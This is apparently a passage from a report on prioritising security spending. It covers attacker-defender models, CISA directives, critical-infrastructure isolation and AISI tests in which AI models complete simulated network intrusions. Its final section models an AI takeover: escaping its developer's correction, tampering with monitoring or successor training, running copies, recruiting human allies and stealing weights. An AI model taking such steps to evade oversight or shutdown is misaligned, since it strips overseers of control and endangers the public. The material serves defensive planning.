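In the worked example, attacker and defender agree on what each target is worth. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, drop that assumption. Their defender knows what it would lose at each target but has only a probability distribution over what each target is worth to the attacker. The attacker knows its own values, sees the defences and strikes one target. The defender should still sometimes leave a target undefended, usually when the budget is small and the targets differ widely in value.

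More surprisingly, a target can be too secure. Suppose the defender would lose 20 if an attack on a monument succeeded and 100 if one on a water plant did. Attacks on the plant succeed half the time, and the defender cannot lower that rate. Half of potential attackers value the monument at 100 and the plant at 50, and the other half value them the other way round.

If attacks on the monument succeed one time in ten, even the attackers who prefer it expect to gain more from the plant (25 against 10), so every attack goes to the plant and the defender's expected loss is 50. The defender can reduce this loss by relaxing security at the monument. If attacks there succeed three times in ten, the attackers who prefer the monument go there instead (30 against 25), and the expected loss falls to 28.

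Few security managers would act on this advice, with good reason, because it requires knowing the attacker's preferences fairly accurately. A milder and more useful lesson is that money spent protecting a low-value asset can do harm as well as go to waste, if it diverts attackers to a target where they would do more damage. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is affordable only for those of more than 100 storeys. If terrorists would be content to attack a 99-storey building instead, the technology protects its buyers but does almost nothing for the country.

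This matters for infrastructure because each owner usually decides alone. In the same model, separate owners spend more in total than a central planner would and still end up worse off, since part of their spending only pushes attacks onto one another. In computer security, owners can instead spend too little, because a company that keeps malware off its own machines also protects everyone it might have infected but doesn't collect that benefit. A shared software supplier probably has this incentive to underspend, whereas two similar banks with separate systems may overspend by pushing attacks onto each other.

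If a defender has N similar targets and cannot tell which one the attacker prefers, each has only a 1/N chance of attack, and beyond some N none is worth defending. Bier concludes that defending large numbers of individual assets is hopeless, and that spending makes sense only when it can focus on a few attractive targets. For example, a small town's water system may be safe simply because there are so many others. But this conclusion depends on the attacker hitting only one target. If an attacker can hit 200 small utilities through the same control software, being one of many no longer protects any of them.

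Bier suggests deterring attackers when there are too many targets to harden. Governments, for example, can threaten to retaliate against terrorists and the states that shelter them. For a misaligned AI, the nearest equivalent may be a high chance that any attempted attack leads people to detect the AI and shut it down. This deterrent would protect every target at once.

The models differ on whether a defender should keep its defences secret. In Bier and colleagues' model, the defender prefers to make them public because visible defences steer the attacker away. Brown and colleagues studied border patrols near Yuma, Arizona, and estimated an 11% chance of detecting an infiltrator who could see their best package of visible measures. The estimate was 60% with a hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks on the infiltrator's preferred route, though they expected infiltrators to discover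 the hidden measures eventually. Secrecy seems to help most when the defender can predict the attacker's route and catch the attacker on it.

Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, analyses a defender who knows which site is weak when the attacker does not. Spending more on the weak site makes it safer but may also reveal the weakness to the attacker.

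### When one loss is enough

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. Both sides choose how much effort to put in. If the number of fronts is large, the defender's expected payoff is zero, even if defending is easier than attacking on each front. Sometimes the defender does best to surrender without spending anything.

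This result is bleaker than the calculation with 20 chokepoints, each of which held 99.9% of the time. That calculation used a fixed chance of holding, whereas Clark and Konrad's attacker can put in more effort as its prospects improve. But surrender makes sense in their model because the defender gains nothing from holding only some of the fronts, while a country that loses one power station still benefits greatly from keeping the rest.

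Whether a takeover resembles this model depends on how much an AI would need to control. Suppose there are three systems, each with an independent 10% chance of falling. If any one of them is enough for a takeover, the AI succeeds about 27% of the time. If it needs all three, it succeeds 0.1% of the time, because the defender only has to hold one. A budget that is far too small in the first case could therefore be enough in the second.

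### Do attackers really move to softer targets?

Most of these results come from displacement, in which an attacker moves to a less protected target after another has been hardened. The best-known evidence concerns airport metal detectors. American airports installed them in 1973, and the economist William Landes found in 1978 that far fewer hijackings followed. Walter Enders says in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that he and Todd Sandler looked further because they expected terrorist groups to economise on scarce resources much as businesses do. If one kind of attack required more resources than before, they expected the groups to switch to similar kinds.

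*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) tested this with quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. It used a vector autoregression, which predicts each type of attack from the recent history of all the types, and added terms for the dates when six policies took effect. If hijackings fall and kidnappings rise by more than past patterns would predict after the detectors are introduced, the model attributes the change to the detectors.

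After the detectors were installed, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. The drop in attacks on diplomats shows that hardening can also reduce attacks it wasn't aimed at. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler later said that terrorists who bypassed well-protected facilities and attacked people instead may have carried out fewer attacks but caused more deaths and injuries.

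The study estimates the effects of six policies on several kinds of attack from only 84 data points in time, one for each quarter over 21 years. It had no comparison group, and other events of the early 1970s could have raised kidnappings at the same time. The increase in kidnappings also doesn't show that the same groups switched to kidnapping.

Later reviewers have been more confident about the drop in hijackings than about the displacement. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime programmes, calls airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. Public Safety Canada's summary of a systematic review also says that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but only that there "may" be displacement to other attacks. The review found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures of any kind.

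Research on ordinary crime has many more cases, and displacement there is often partial or absent. Guerette and Bowers (2009, *Criminology*) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and the opposite effect, in which crime also fell outside the protected area or type of target, in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall comparison, displacement to nearby areas tended to be smaller than the gain from the measure.

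The effect of steering locks on car theft depended on how many cars had them. Webb (1994), which compares three countries, describes how West Germany required the locks on all cars in the early 1960s and saw a lasting fall in thefts. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971, and thieves turned to older cars without locks, which remained plentiful for years.

Partial displacement still helps a defender who wants fewer thefts, because many burglars and car thieves act on an opportunity and give up when it disappears. It is much less reassuring against an attacker who wants one particular outcome and will keep looking for a way to achieve it. The terrorists in the metal detector study were closer to this kind of attacker, though they had limited people and money. An AI with cheap labour would lose less by changing targets than thieves or terrorists do, so planners should probably assume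 that it will move to any substitute it can find.

### Splitting the budget between priority targets and baseline security

Baseline security is the minimum protection expected of every system. It costs more per listed target than dedicated protection, but it also covers targets that nobody listed. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) examines a similar choice for governments, which can guard individual sites or pay for border defence and intelligence work that protects all the sites if it succeeds.

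In the worked example, if a unit of baseline spending protects each target only a quarter as well as a unit spent on that target alone, the defender should spend nothing on the baseline when there are just the three known targets. The levelled plan splits each additional unit between two targets, so a unit of baseline spending would have to be at least half as effective on each of them as a unit spent on that target alone.

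With the unlisted target worth 30, moving about 0.51 of the defender's budget of 2 to the baseline reduces the attacker's best gain from 30 to 26.4. That is close to the 25.3 the defender could have achieved by knowing about the target, even though the defender never identified it. If the list was complete after all, this split weakens the defence, since the attacker's gain is 26.4 instead of 23.3. A real defender can't work out the ideal split because it doesn't know what it has missed, but the less it trusts its list, the more it should spend on the baseline.

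If the attacker strikes every target, baseline spending becomes more worthwhile as the number of unlisted targets grows. With one unlisted target worth 30, the first small amount of baseline spending reduces the total loss slightly less than the same money spent on the priority targets would. With two such targets, it reduces the loss by about 25% more.

Some baseline measures are cheap to extend once an organisation has them. In its November 2026 alert on AI attack tools, according to MeriTalk, CISA recommended:

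- taking unneeded systems off the internet
- requiring login checks that resist phishing
- giving each account only the access it needs
- dividing networks into segments
- keeping logs on a separate platform that intruders cannot alter

Most of these measures also slow an intruder who got in through a system nobody listed. None does much to stop an attacker who avoids computers, for example by persuading an official to hand over authority.

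### Ranking fixes by risk: Directive 26-04

The main American attempt to ration security work across a whole government is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, the June 2026 order that set the three-day deadlines for federal agencies. In its announcement, CISA (2026) said agencies should fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. The order sets a baseline for all federal information systems, including those that contractors run for agencies, but ranks the work within that baseline.

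The deadline for each flaw depends on the four criteria already described: exposure to the internet, presence in CISA's catalogue, ease of automation, and total or partial control. Each has two possible answers, which gives 16 combinations. The security vendor Tenable sorts them into five tiers in its guide to the directive:

| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| Three days, plus a forensic check for intruders | Flaw in CISA's catalogue that gives total control |
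| Three days | Exposed system with an automatable flaw that gives total control, even if it is not in the catalogue |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue, and some high-risk ones outside it |
| 60 days | Unexposed system with an automatable flaw that gives partial control |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors present |

CISA publishes its answers on the last three criteria for every publicly reported flaw, so an agency only has to determine whether its own system is exposed. Deadlines change when the answers to the criteria change, so an agency that cannot patch a system in three days may get more time by taking it off the internet. For a short-staffed team, this is often better than rushing the patch.

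The forensic check is needed because an intruder who got in before the patch may still be there afterwards. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the recommended timetable, which begins when CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue. Agencies should determine within two hours whether the flaw requires a check, preserve evidence and patch within 24 hours, and report what they found within 72 hours.

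In terms of the attacker–defender model, the directive ranks flaws mainly by the attacker's chance of success rather than by the value of the target. Its criterion that comes closest to measuring value is how much control of a system a flaw would give an intruder. But a flaw that gives total control of a forgotten test server gets the same deadline as one that gives total control of an agency's sign-in service, so agencies still need their lists of High Value Assets.

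Deferring fixes also carries a risk. In the model, leaving low-value targets undefended is right because an attacker gains little there and goes no further. In a real network, an intruder may combine several minor flaws into one route, and a system that can't be reached from the internet is easy to reach from the machine next to it. Agencies can limit this risk by checking deferred flaws against their attack graphs and fixing sooner any that lie on a route to a priority system.

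The directive's requirement to find systems may be its most useful one for concentrated defence, because it makes agencies search directly for the target worth 30. They must continuously identify and tag everything they own that outsiders can reach, and report their exposed addresses and domain names every quarter.

Agencies had 180 days from 10 June, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules. Under the directive, agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, compared with the 43-day median in Verizon's data. The directive frees up time for this mainly by letting them postpone fixing the rest.

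## Hardening the chosen systems and testing whether they hold

A three-day patching deadline can't help with a flaw that nobody has discovered yet, so defenders give their highest-priority systems additional protections that still work after an intruder has broken some of the software.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from other networks | An intruder moving from the office network into the control network | Anyone already inside, and malware carried in on a memory stick |
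| Separate accounts and administrators | Stolen office passwords working on control computers | Theft of the control staff's own passwords |
| One-way data link | Commands coming in along the link that carries readings out | Every other connection |
| Mechanical limit | One physical outcome, whoever controls the software | Every other outcome |
| Independent logs | An intruder erasing the evidence | The intrusion itself |
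| Rehearsed recovery | A long outage | The first hours of damage, and stolen data |

Separation between networks can be much weaker than it looks on a diagram. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote *CI Fortify* (2026) with its American, British and Canadian counterparts. The guide defines networks as physically separate if they share no switches, routers or computers, and nobody can control the vital network's backup generators from the other network. Many organisations instead use virtual networks, which share a switch and rely on settings to keep their traffic apart. An intruder who takes over the switch can change those settings, so the agencies accept virtual networks only as a stopgap.

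Shared services are another weak point. If control-room logins depend on the office directory, disconnecting the two networks may lock operators out of the pump controls. Shared storage, backups and clocks can create similar problems.

### Choosing measures for one water utility

The fictional utility with 30 unstaffed pumping stations can't afford all six measures in one year. A dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful dose is a good first purchase, because it works however an intruder gets in.

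A separate directory for the control room should probably come next, because the staff directory scored highest for loss and tied for highest for misuse. With a second directory, an intruder who takes over the staff directory cannot use it to sign in to the pumps, and operators can keep working if the staff directory fails. Few measures help against both disruption and intruders taking control. The drawback is upkeep, since someone must close two accounts whenever an engineer leaves, and a forgotten account gives intruders a way in.

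The utility should also keep offline copies of the software and settings for its pump controllers and control-room server. An intruder could tamper with the copies on the backup server, but nobody can reach a disconnected drive over the network.

Office staff still need readings from the plant. A one-way link, or data diode, would supply them, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly deployed diode can disrupt operations, for example by blocking replies that some programs need. A utility without a specialist might do better to keep an ordinary link and add a switch that physically disconnects it. The remote access gateway could stay unplugged until an operator connects it for a job. Independent logs come last here only because the utility has nobody to watch them at night, but they would still help staff identify backups made before an intrusion.

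### CI Fortify: running vital systems in isolation

The Australian and American governments now want operators to be able to keep running with their most important systems cut off from everything else. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (October 2025) calls for operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely if necessary. CISA launched an American version in May 2026, partly in response to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that American officials believe was preparation for sabotage.

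CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their telecoms, internet, vendors and other suppliers will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to the control network, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Together, the American and Australian guidance gives operators this sequence:

1. Identify the critical customers, such as hospitals and military bases, and set a delivery target for them in megawatts or gallons a day.
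2. Find the smallest set of operational technology that can meet the target.
3. Record every connection to those systems, including office networks, vendors' remote access, cloud services and other utilities.
4. Build points where staff can disconnect them, and decide in advance what would trigger each disconnection.
5. Disconnect, and run the service by manual or alternative means for as long as the crisis lasts.
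6. Restore or replace any system that fails, without outside help if necessary.

The first step works better in some sectors than in others. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, pointed out that an electricity company can choose to supply one customer over another, but water systems aren't designed to do that. The water utility could set a target that covers its hospital, but meeting that target would require keeping up pressure for much of the town.

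A company can disconnect its systems in stages. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, a fictional electricity company first cuts off remote workers, then access from its own offices. Next it closes all other links between the office and control networks, followed by less important links to other operators. Complete isolation is the last stage. Roth said a decision to go offline can take an hour. Setting the triggers in advance should shorten that time, and managers can take the less disruptive early stages on weak evidence.

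If Colonial Pipeline's managers had prepared to run the pumps without the business network, they might not have had to shut the pipeline down. But isolation can't remove an intruder who is already inside, or malware set to act later, so the Australian plan includes rebuilding. Isolation also doesn't remove an AI tool that the operator has installed within the boundary.

### What isolation costs and how long it can last

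Isolation mainly takes staff time, because people must do the work that used to happen automatically between the disconnected networks. Suppose the water utility reaches its 30 stations through a telephone company's network, and that network fails. If someone must check each station three times a day, and each check takes 40 minutes including the drive, the visits take 60 hours a day. That would require about 11 full-time workers to cover all seven days of the week. Over three months, the utility would spend 5,400 hours on visits alone.

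If the utility had built its own encrypted radio links, the stations could keep running automatically without most of those visits. The burden of isolation therefore depends heavily on what an operator builds beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that companies with scattered sites or services that need the internet may not be able to isolate completely. It advises them to strengthen the boundary and prepare to rebuild quickly.

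Risks also grow the longer isolation lasts. Systems miss security patches, outside specialists can see less of what is happening, and staff move files on memory sticks, which can carry malware. The computers that check those sticks may also miss updates. Trucks can still deliver treatment chemicals, but in a national crisis every utility will compete for the same chemicals, fuel and repair crews.

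Australia's three months and CISA's "weeks to months" are planning goals, not evidence that operators can last that long. In September 2026 CISA was still assessing whether its partners could isolate and recover, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. Matthew Rogers, an industrial control specialist at the agency, said, "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work." Operators may not even know what to disconnect. An executive at the security vendor Elisity claimed in an article on longform.social that most cannot list the third parties they depend on, though Elisity has an interest in saying so.

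CISA has limited capacity to help. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, reports that workload concerns led CISA to end the six assessments in September. Staff cuts affected the regional offices that support them, although the administration has approved 329 hires across the agency. Small operators without their own security staff are probably hurt most by the loss of the assessments.

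CISA is also working with the US Army on a narrower version of the same problem. Their working group is moving from designating whole companies as critical to defence to identifying the specific capabilities the military needs (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience*). For a base that needs electricity, this might mean protecting one substation and its controls before the rest of the utility. In May 2026 officials met local leaders at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, and the group was still developing targets for how well each capability should withstand and recover from an attack. The narrower focus will save money only if the group traces dependencies well, since a substation can fail because of a problem in a control room many miles away.

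### Giving defenders the strongest AI models first

Some AI companies give selected defenders early or less restricted access to their strongest models so that the defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026 and withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Most of these partners supply software that millions of other organisations run, so one fix can protect many systems that no one has listed as critical.

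Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, an average of roughly 200 each. Anthropic says that how fast people can verify, disclose and patch these flaws now limits progress. A better tool for finding flaws therefore adds to the queue that Verizon measured. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements.

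OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is open to more applicants, and is offered to qualified companies and security practitioners for authorised defensive work. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes the company as recommending the lower of its two tiers, Daybreak Blue, to most defenders. Some members can also use a model that is less likely to refuse risky security tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that partners such as Cisco, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike use Daybreak's models to protect their customers.

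The companies disagree about who should get access. OpenAI wrote that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", according to CyberScoop. Wider access reaches more defenders but gives criminals more chances to pose as defenders or steal an approved account. A small group is easier to vet, but about 200 organisations is very few when the United States alone has some 50,000 community water systems. Most of those systems will benefit only if their suppliers take part and they then install the fixes.

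*OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) describes OpenAI's September pledge of $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, with priority for defenders short of resources. Even free access to a model won't be enough for a utility that has nobody to check the model's findings.

British trials give some idea of that work. Government teams used frontier models to search public code repositories and made 407 security findings, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. By October, two pilot schemes had helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also used several models to test its own live systems. The models found critical flaws that its staff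 had missed, and the best ones combined several flaws to reach data they weren't authorised to see. But searching the source code produced many unreliable reports, which engineers who knew the system had to sort through.

Defenders' head start is also short. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the strongest models by four to six months. If that gap holds, suppliers have about that long to fix the vulnerabilities a new model can find and get the fixes to customers. They have less time against attackers who misuse or steal a leading model.

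### Testing with human attackers

A threat-led penetration test checks whether protections stop a realistic attacker. Specialists first study who is likely to attack the organisation and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on its live systems, usually aiming at its critical functions, while only a few people in the organisation know about the test. Afterwards, the testers and defenders compare what the testers did with what the defenders noticed.

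The Bank of England introduced such tests for British finance in 2014 under the name CBEST, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. EU law now requires the financial firms that regulators select to be tested at least every three years. Individual results stay confidential, but the Bank of England publishes common findings. These have included failures of baseline security, such as poorly protected passwords and weak detection, at firms that know they are important.

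In August 2026, CISA published the results of two tests on critical infrastructure. Its testers gained a foothold in both organisations. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes how, at a government body, they took over several workstations, gained wide privileges and moved to other systems without a response from the security team. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that security tools had raised alerts but staff failed to act on them. At a water facility, the security team caught and isolated the first intrusion. CISA then gave its testers a position inside the network, and the team still intercepted some of their activity.

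Both organisations had asked for the test, so they may be more careful than most, and two cases are too few to tell how common either result is. But the results differed because of how people responded to the intrusion. More detection tools would have done little for the government body until someone acted on the alerts.

Sector exercises test coordination between organizations. In GridEx, which the North American grid's reliability regulator has run every two years since 2011, utilities and agencies rehearse their response to a simulated attack. The exercise can reveal that two companies expect help from the same repair crew, or that nobody knows who may order a shutdown. It doesn't show whether an intruder could get through a particular firewall, because nobody attacks the real equipment.

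A recovery drill needs a deadline based on how long the service can continue without the system. If the utility's water towers hold 18 hours of supply and staff need 30 hours to rebuild the pump controls, the town will go without water for 12 hours, however good the backups are. A full rebuild exercise would have shown Maersk that it had no backups of its domain controllers. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to test the isolation of all vital systems periodically, because testing one at a time can miss a dependency between them. Operators nervous about this can start small, such as by checking whether staff can reach one another when the phones are down.

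### Testing with AI attackers

AISI runs AI models in simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to measure how well they attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must carry out the attack on its own.

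| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial control) | Not completed |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened network) | Failed every attempt |
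| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress by itself, because two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower, the industrial range, is stronger evidence. In April the model got stuck in the range's office systems, so AISI could not tell how well it would handle industrial equipment. A month later AISI reported that the newer version had completed the whole range three times. At a waterworks, the computers between the office and the pumps may therefore delay such a model but won't reliably stop it.

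AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test's fictional company has separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated computer for administrators. AISI didn't plant a route to the target, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both found one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

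Zero Energy's builders had not deliberately created any attack routes, and the models worked out their own by experimenting and building tools. Defenders should therefore expect capable attackers to find links that are missing from their attack graphs, and should value measures that work regardless of the route.

But The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to what it detected. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 5% chance of prompting a response that ended the attack. The probability of avoiding such a response at every step would be 0.95^32, or about 0.19, so a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance at each step, it would fall only to 43%.

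The true chance depends on the defender, and it was close to zero at the government body that CISA tested. Working hours matter too. An attack that began at 5 p.m. and took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would finish at about 8:25 the next morning, before anyone at many small organisations had started work. GPT-6 Astra's slower run would fit into a weekend.

Other details make Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's protections, and the network had no recent patches. A router error also gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to break into. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute called this "a position of assumed compromise". The runs therefore reveal little about getting in from outside. The error is also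 a warning to operators, because specialists had built this network with great care and one setting still undid part of its separation.

In other respects, the NCSC noted, Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. It has none of the old equipment and forgotten accounts that most companies accumulate. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

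AISI plans to give the next version stronger isolation and to start models both inside and outside the network. A range with a competent security team on duty would be even more useful, because the present results don't measure the protection such a team provides.

### When protection causes harm

To prepare for isolation, an operator must list which systems are vital, what connects to them and how to cut each link. Like the maps that Idaho's teams make, this file would help anyone who stole it, so operators should keep it offline and limit who sees it. But secrecy may protect them less than it used to. The Astra models needed no map of Zero Energy, so hiding one will delay a capable AI attacker less than it delays a human newcomer.

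Protective tools can become a shared weakness. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Programmes that give the same AI model to many defenders carry a similar risk, since all of them may miss whatever the model misses. An operator can reduce the danger by installing updates on a few machines first, and by making sure its pump controls don't depend on the same security product as its office computers.

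Isolation can also slow repairs. Some industrial software will not start on a replacement computer until it has contacted a licensing server, and Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* advises operators to identify such requirements before a crisis. A supplier's engineer who usually fixes faults remotely may have to travel to the site. Operators can arrange offline licences and spare parts in advance, but they will only find out what they have missed by attempting a repair while disconnected from outside networks.

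A false alarm can cause all of these problems without any attack. AI attackers work quickly, so defenders are under pressure to let software disconnect systems automatically. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in critical environments "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself". A sensible compromise based on the staged plan would be for software to cut off remote workers within seconds, since a mistake there does little harm, and for an operator who understands the plant to decide whether to isolate it completely.

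## Listing what an AI would need to control in order to take power

A utility that isolates its pumps and tests its backups is protecting systems chosen because losing them would cause harm. A list of what an AI would need to control has to start from a different outcome, the AI taking power. Analysts can use the method of Idaho National Laboratory's teams, who first pick the worst event and then work backwards to what an attacker would have to reach.

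Working backwards from a takeover gives three stages. First, the AI keeps its developer from correcting it or switching it off. Then it gathers enough resources to act on a large scale. Finally, it can stop people from taking power back.

Anything that would help an AI at one of these stages belongs on the list, but it is a chokepoint only if the AI cannot manage without it and few enough people control it. Suppose an AI needs to rent one server, and each supplier would independently refuse with probability 0.99. With ten suppliers, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^10, or about 90%. With 500, it is less than 1%, so defenders can't rely on refusal even though the AI still needs a server.

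### RAND's extinction study

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team set out to disprove its own hypothesis, which was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team examined three:

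- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would most likely survive.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find communities that had isolated themselves.
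- **Climate.** A few hundred megatons of certain gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The team could not rule out the second scenario. It called the third a true extinction threat but could not clearly see what an AI would contribute to it, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

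In all three scenarios, the AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Vermeer says an AI's attempt to cause human extinction would fail if any of the four requirements were missing, so defenders would only have to deny it one of them. But an AI that wants power doesn't need to want everyone dead, and if it leaves people alive, they can keep running the power stations. That removes two of the four requirements. It also makes physical systems easier to control, because people who follow the AI's instructions can operate them for it.

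The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, makes a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, so Germany took control by killing roughly 0.01% of the population. The group argues that an AI in control could then bring about extinction at any pace.

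The general point is right, but the Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb more cities. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, and we can't infer its size from the deaths in one city. A takeover also has to last, and German control ended within five years.

### Copies, abilities and the chance to intervene

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean AIs killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He argues that AIs could do this without superhuman intelligence. A developer that trained an AI as capable as a person could use the same computers to run a vast number of copies, and the copies could earn money and recruit human allies. The allies could rent servers and buy property for the AIs. Since the property would legally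 belong to people, the authorities might not notice anything wrong.

To estimate how many copies of an AI a developer can run for a year, divide the computing used in training by what one copy uses in a year. If training takes 10^30 operations and a copy needs 10^14 a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year, the developer can run about 320 million copies. With a training run a thousand times smaller, it can run 320,000. By Karnofsky's argument, the list should therefore include large-scale computing power, along with money and a site that people cannot easily shut down.

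Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) says the AI itself must outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would serve those plans. Defenders cannot put these traits on a list of assets. But Carlsmith also gave only a 40% chance that misaligned AIs already seeking power in highly damaging ways would go on to disempower humanity. This is one philosopher's judgement, but it suggests that defenders may still have chances to intervene after AIs have begun seeking power in these ways.

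The 2026 International AI Safety Report said current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios says AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The safety report came out in February 2026, before GPT-6 Astra broke through AISI's hardened network, so it doesn't show what the newest models could do.

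### The model's weights and the developer's own systems

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. A copy outside the developer's control would let an AI survive being switched off. A misaligned AI may also be able to seek power without stealing its weights, because it already runs on the developer's computers and could tamper with its monitoring or with the training of its successor.

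When a model's weights are secret, these internal systems are as close to a chokepoint as anything on the list, because every copy runs on servers that the developer or an approved cloud company controls. Whoever controls the servers can stop running the model. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and the substitute is an open-weight model, which is a few months behind them.

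The best-known scale for protecting weights comes from another RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
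| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

These budgets were set before AI attackers became cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's network cost $168 a run, so the $10,000 budget for level 2 would now pay for about 60 of them. Nevo's team also counted 38 distinct ways to steal weights, so a developer with strong defenses against most of them could still have its weights stolen.

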